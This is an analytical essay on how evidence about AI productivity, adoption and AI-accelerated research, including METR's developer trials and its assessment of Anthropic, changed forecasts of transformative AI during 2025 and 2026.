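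The METR trial measured AI's usefulness only with the tools of early 2025, and a small improvement in reliability can make a large difference. Suppose a change takes 20 minutes by hand, while prompting the AI and checking its work takes 10. If unusable work has to be redone by hand, the change takes about 21 minutes on average when the AI's work is usable 44% of the time, 16 minutes at 70%, and 12 at 90%. A tool that slightly slows people down may therefore be only one or two generations away from saving them a lot of time. Becker and colleagues thought that developers like those in their trial might soon see a significant speedup if progress continued.

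However, reliability may improve more slowly than test scores. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reported his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Reliability here includes whether an agent succeeds consistently, copes with small changes, detects its own failures, and avoids irreversible damage. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark can take over the tasks it succeeds on if they are always the same ones, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything it does.

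The METR trial is therefore a good reason to expect useful AI later than test scores alone suggest. But it is not evidence that progress is slow, because a single measurement cannot show whether the gap between test scores and usefulness is growing or shrinking.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks after AI 2027 came out. They compare AI to electricity, and Narayanan expects it to be as transformative as the industrial revolution, so they are less skeptical than their title suggests. They disagree with AI 2027 mainly in expecting the transformation to take decades.

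They divide the path from a new capability to its economic effects into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's talk, and the last column shows where the evidence from 2025 fits.

| Stage | Example in software | Evidence from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Models learn to write code | METR's time horizons |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | METR's developer trial |
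| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with agents | Company pilots and adoption surveys |
| Adaptation | Firms make software for each team instead of buying it | Almost none |

Narayanan thinks adaptation is the slowest stage and has barely started, even in software. He compares it to the electrification of factories, which once used belts and gears to carry power from a large steam engine. Replacing the steam engine with an electric one helped little. The gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

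He also estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the finished product. Even if coding took no time, an engineer could therefore produce at most 1.5 times as much.

This position does not depend on AI being weak. Its authors found it strange that more people became interested in the essay after GPT-5 disappointed many in August 2025. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. Low profits from AI in 2025 likewise fit their view but don't show that it is right, because firms would also have earned little if the models had not been good enough yet.

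*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious. A hospital may take years to buy a tool for predicting sepsis, but its doctors can open ChatGPT themselves. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most medical uses are much more ordinary, such as transcribing notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

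Alexander's other reply, which is more important for forecasts, is that AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI well, and can use their newest models immediately. If those models speed up AI research, the companies could develop far more capable AI while other firms are still testing AI in pilot projects. Electricity is a poor comparison here because electric motors did not help design their successors.

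Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Narayanan. She distinguished the time when AI has replaced every job, which depends on the most conservative employers, from the time when it first has explosive consequences somewhere. She worried that companies would use AI mainly for AI research, so that the rest of the world would see little effect until very late. In that case, weak adoption and profits in 2025 would be compatible with transformative AI a few years later.

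Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster AI research would not remove obstacles outside the laboratory. Clinical trials, for example, often require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. They also think AI must learn many skills by working in real organizations. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of their essay, is subtitled "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" If it can't, AI companies will have to wait for slower organizations.

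Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for slow organizational adoption. In 2025, they also admitted that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies' internal trials and records showed that the companies were rapidly handing broad decisions to AI. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

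Slow adoption is strong evidence against forecasts that ordinary firms will transform the economy by using AI within two or three years, but much weaker evidence against forecasts that a few companies will develop extremely capable AI in that time.

### Whether AI was speeding up its own development

Short forecasts such as AI 2027 rely on a feedback loop in AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that, in some economic models, this loop compresses many years of progress into months. But if AI does not speed up skilled programmers, the loop may not have started. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, said METR's trial result had lengthened his timelines somewhat.

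The METR trial is more relevant to short forecasts than company pilots or adoption rates are, because it tested whether AI helped experts change complicated software, which is a large part of AI research. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the staff of a few AI companies to work faster. A bank's failed pilot does not slow that loop, and even if every firm in the country used AI to write emails, that would not directly bring better models any sooner.

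Even so, a feedback loop could be weak at first. If Lifland and Jurkovic's guess about algorithmic progress is right, a 50% rise in researchers' productivity would speed up overall AI progress by only 7% or 8%, which outsiders would hardly notice. A forecaster could therefore accept that there was no strong loop in early 2025 and still expect one soon. The trial is more of a problem for the fastest scenarios, such as AI 2027, which has algorithmic progress running 50% faster by early 2026, about a year after the developers did most of their tasks.

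The developers in the trial also differed from the staff of AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It gives two reasons why staff at these companies gain more from AI than most workers do. The staff know the models well enough to choose suitable tasks, and the companies test and adapt new models on AI research because it is the work they know best. The staff also often use new models before the public does.

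One company employee at the workshop had used AI to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. A trial that times a fixed list of tasks would miss a gain like this. Code for a research experiment may need to work only once, while the maintainers in METR's trial had to write code that their projects could keep for years. AI also does best where a computer can check the result, which is why Narayanan thinks it might soon greatly improve the speed and efficiency of AI systems.

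Other differences make AI less useful to AI companies than a coding trial might suggest. Toner and colleagues distinguish engineering work, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from scientific work, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding how to use computing power. Faster coding does little for scientific work. Many engineers at AI companies are also experts on their own code, as METR's developers were.

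AI probably helped these companies more than it helped the maintainers, but nobody outside the companies could tell how much more. Better data might not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress toward automated research or an early plateau, and that each group could reconcile new evidence with its expectations. If a company showed that its researchers had become 30% faster, the first group might see the start of a feedback loop, while the second might see a better programming tool.

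### Discounting reports from AI companies

Many claims that the loop has started come from people inside AI companies. At the July 2025 workshop, a successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Anthropic has reported that its security engineers solve certain problems three times as fast with Claude Code, though these problems had taken only 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying code snippets from a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. These accounts show that working habits have changed, but they do not compare similar work with and without AI.

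Companies may also present their results in a flattering way. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs, so outsiders could not check how much the agents had copied from existing systems. The critics still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

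METR's trial gives a different reason for doubt. Its developers had no AI product to sell, yet they believed AI had saved them 20% of their time when they had taken 19% longer. Two calculations show how much such an error could matter for larger claims. The first divides the reported speed by 1.5, because the developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (1.19 divided by 0.80). The second adds the error, 39% of the time the work would take by hand, to the time a person claims to need with AI.

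| Reported speed with AI | Reported speed divided by 1.5 | With 39% of the original time added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 6.7x | 2.0x |

Both methods turn a reported 1.25x speedup into a slowdown, because that is what happened in the trial. But under the same methods, someone who reports 3x would still be working 1.4 to 2 times as fast as without AI. The perception gap is therefore a strong reason to doubt small reported gains but a weaker reason to dismiss large ones. Neither method is well tested, since both apply the average error of 16 people to different people and tools.

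Reports from staff at AI companies might need to be discounted more heavily, because the staff may own shares and their employers choose which stories to publish, or less heavily if long practice has made the staff better judges. The machine learning experts who forecast the trial's result, some of them from leading AI companies, had practice with AI and still wrongly predicted a large speedup, although they were judging other people's work rather than their own.

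Studies by outsiders can also be wrong, by making the gains look too small. METR thinks its second trial underestimated the speedup, mainly because many developers refused to work without AI. It would be a mistake to reject every insider's report and assume the outside trials are right.

Some measures depend less on anyone's impressions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how it divides research spending between staff and capital such as computing equipment. It also recommends randomized trials inside the companies. These would be the most direct test of whether AI is speeding up AI research, but they would take much more effort.

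### Ranking the three findings of 2025

A finding should make transformative AI seem further away only if the finding was more likely in a world where such AI is distant than in one where it is near. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{near} \mid \text{finding})}{P(\text{far} \mid \text{finding})} = \frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{near})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{far})}$$

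Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within a few years, or odds of 1 to 4. If a finding was twice as likely in a world where transformative AI is further off as in one where it is near, the odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If it was equally likely in both, the forecast should stay at 20%.

METR's developer trial should have moved forecasts the most, because it was randomized and measured skilled software work, which AI companies need to speed up for the feedback loop to start. But it should have moved them only modestly, because the developers differed from the companies' staff and the tools were improving quickly. Economists and machine learning experts had both expected a large speedup, so the result did not clearly favor either group's view of AI. The slowdown became less relevant as newer tools replaced those of early 2025, but the perception gap remains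 useful because forecasters still have to decide how far to trust people who say AI has made them faster.

The MIT report comes second, but only because of its interviews. The 95% figure should not have changed any forecasts, since most of the organizations it counts as failures had never piloted a specialized tool. In the interviews, however, people said that AI forgot their corrections and could not be trusted with projects lasting weeks. An AI would have to overcome both problems to do a researcher's job. The interviews are weak evidence, because the sample was small and they covered the tools of 2024 and early 2025.

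The dip in the Census data should have changed forecasts the least. It could easily have been chance, and by October 2026 large firms were using AI far more than before. Even a real decline would have been weak evidence about AI research. Adoption matters more to those who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to transform the economy through ordinary firms over decades. But a fall of 1.5 percentage points over one summer is too small and brief to change that forecast either.

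## How forecasts moved from 2025 to late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, pushed its forecasts back during 2025, then brought them forward three times in 2026. It publishes its forecasts with dates and usually with reasons, so readers can check how strongly evidence about productivity influenced them.

### Longer forecasts in 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its members' median dates for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

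| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed the July change to corrections to the group's model "and downlift". He almost certainly meant the slowdown found in METR's first trial, since downlift is the opposite of uplift and METR published the trial that month. The slowdown had also lengthened Kokotajlo's timelines. Lifland did not say how much of the two-year change came from each reason.

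The trial was not among the stated reasons for the group's new model of December 2025, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five years as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
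| New estimates for time horizons and other inputs | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing power | about 1 year |

The first row covers two flaws in the old model. The model ignored diminishing returns, so in it, an AI that doubled research output would double the pace of progress forever, even though improvements become harder to find. It also overestimated how much AIs less capable than a superhuman coder would speed up research, partly because of the bug that Lifland and Jurkovic had found.

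METR's trial appears only in a footnote, as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The group wrote that improving its model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Kokotajlo wanted more uplift studies. He thought a good one every six months would be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons, but nobody had produced such a series.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their group's scenario against events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

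At 65% of the pace in AI 2027, an event that the scenario puts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would come about 32 months after publication, in December 2027. The rise from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario puts in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

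The overall figure combines predictions that were met with others that were missed. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. AI's effect on research was also behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They did not say whether they lowered it because of METR's trial, which covered the same months.

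By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had seen faster progress in coding agents than they expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought full coding automation would require a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, and he now thought one year would be enough. If horizons double every four months, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

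### Coding uplift as an input

Neither change settled what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers. In August the group therefore added a second method, based on how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume in the simplest version that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

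$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Here $u_0$ is today's uplift, $d$ is the doubling time in months, and $u(t)$ is the uplift after $t$ months. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and full coding automation at an uplift of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts full coding automation in May 2028.

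Kokotajlo took his lower bound of 1.04x for present productivity from METR's second trial, in which new developers saved 4% of their time. Starting from 1.04x instead of 2x would delay full coding automation by about 23 months, to 2030. Uncertainty about present productivity therefore matters, but the rapid growth in the model limits its effect on the forecast.

The growth rate is harder to defend. It relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. Lifland and colleagues note in a footnote that the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the second is a different kind of average. They argue that the growth is still real if staff always exaggerate to the same degree. But if staff overestimated their uplift as much as developers did in METR's first trial, the reported 1.25x would really be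 a slowdown, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a negative gain.

The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Its median dates for full coding automation, meaning that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, were by then much earlier than in January:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
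|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, who published a forecast for the first time in August, gave January 2029.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The group's next change followed an investigation inside Anthropic, which had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff. A small team did this for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The data covered training methods, computing power, staffing and test results for unreleased models. Lorica reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees.

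METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. It tentatively attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

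The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Measuring how fast the models improve avoids relying on staff to estimate how fast they work. But an index has no natural unit, so twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents the same improvement at every level. The result also depends on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Lorica gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across different methods, and 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR's estimate is for "well specified tasks".

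The role of AI is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how quickly Anthropic would have progressed in the same year without its models, and most of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

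Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80%. METR's two developer trials had unflattering or inconclusive results for AI tools, so it has no record of exaggerating the tools' benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He was not surprised himself, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

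In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Faster progress and faster staff

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7x acceleration from AI alone. They stressed that this is a much bigger claim than AI making employees 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She had joined METR by then but did not work on the assessment.

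If better algorithms and more computing power each contribute half of normal progress, as AI 2027 assumed, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, making researchers four times as productive only doubles the pace of discovery, because they have no more computing power than before. Together these assumptions give

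$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{L}$$

where $L$ is how many times as productive the staff are with AI, and $P$ is the pace of overall progress compared with the pace without AI.

| Staff productivity | Progress in algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.15x |
| 2.6x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| 9x | 3x | 2x |

Staff who are 1.7 times as productive would therefore speed up AI progress by only about 15%. For AI to speed up progress by 1.7x, staff would have to be nearly six times as productive. Cotra thinks the figure at Anthropic may have reached about 10x, because the company has already made the easier discoveries and each new one takes more work. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

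These figures are far above anything in METR's developer trials and above Kwa's estimate of about 2.5x, which was based on Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. In the formula, 2.5x gives an overall pace of about 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range. AI may have improved a great deal between spring and October, and it may help with parts of research that lines of code don't measure. If these don't explain the gap, either the formula is wrong or AI was contributing less than METR thought.

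### Forecasts of 2027

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

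In August Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Even his version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7x acceleration by November below 4%. The group had also thought in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of AI 2027's pace. It now calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the new forecasts, which the group supported with several calculations:

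| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgment, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Productivity gains reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates are too early. The first method also keeps only the few simulated futures that match what happened. The model gave that result less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong in ways that also affect the remaining runs. Adding an estimate of a 1.2x acceleration in May moves this method's date later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because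 they considered the matter urgent, and they said their analysis of why the model had failed was highly preliminary.

The researcher Tom Davidson (2026) drew a narrower conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings moved him strongly toward expecting AI to fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderately toward expecting what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after that automation until it produced superintelligence.

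An explosion requires a feedback loop that gets stronger even if computing power stays fixed. Davidson examines each link:

- Better models have to provide more research labor. He thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models seems to have brought a large increase in labor.
- More labor has to produce more research even when computing power for experiments is limited. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops any acceleration, but a shortage could still bite later.
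- More research has to produce better models. He thinks this link is slightly stronger than before, since some of the recent progress came from improvements that were easier to find than expected.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is still uncertain, so a company could automate its research in 2027 without setting one off. Even then, he expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast, which he thinks society could not handle.

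### Time horizons and judgment in November 2026

METR published new tests of public models on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the 207-day doubling time METR measured in early 2025. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

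Models did worse on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check each attempt. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because the result may take months to emerge.

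Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

This weakness matters for the forecasts of 2027, because a superhuman AI researcher has to choose good experiments as well as carry them out. There is some evidence that models are also getting better at choosing them. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research judgment. But those tasks had answers that could be checked, and designing a useful test has no such answer. The two results are compatible if models judge well mainly on tasks where training can reward good judgment.

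### Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, moved in a similar direction but was more cautious. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported less progress in coding agents than he had expected and predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

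In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he later raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Even so, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That was well below METR's central estimate.

The writer Benjamin Todd also changed his assessment. Before METR's report, he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. In November he extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that AI could be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027.

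Others were unconvinced, including Naam (2026), who compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths he inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure.

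A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast, by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. His evidence covers only four months at one company, and his comparison converts one kind of score into another. If he is right, the objection also affects METR's assessment of Anthropic, which rests largely on well-specified tasks.

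Economists can accept that AI is progressing rapidly and still expect the economy to change slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), Moll and Imas wrote that an explosion in AI's capabilities was already happening, but that economic growth above 10% a year was extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggested 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that AI could raise growth to 10% or 15%, but Moll and Imas pointed out that the company's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.
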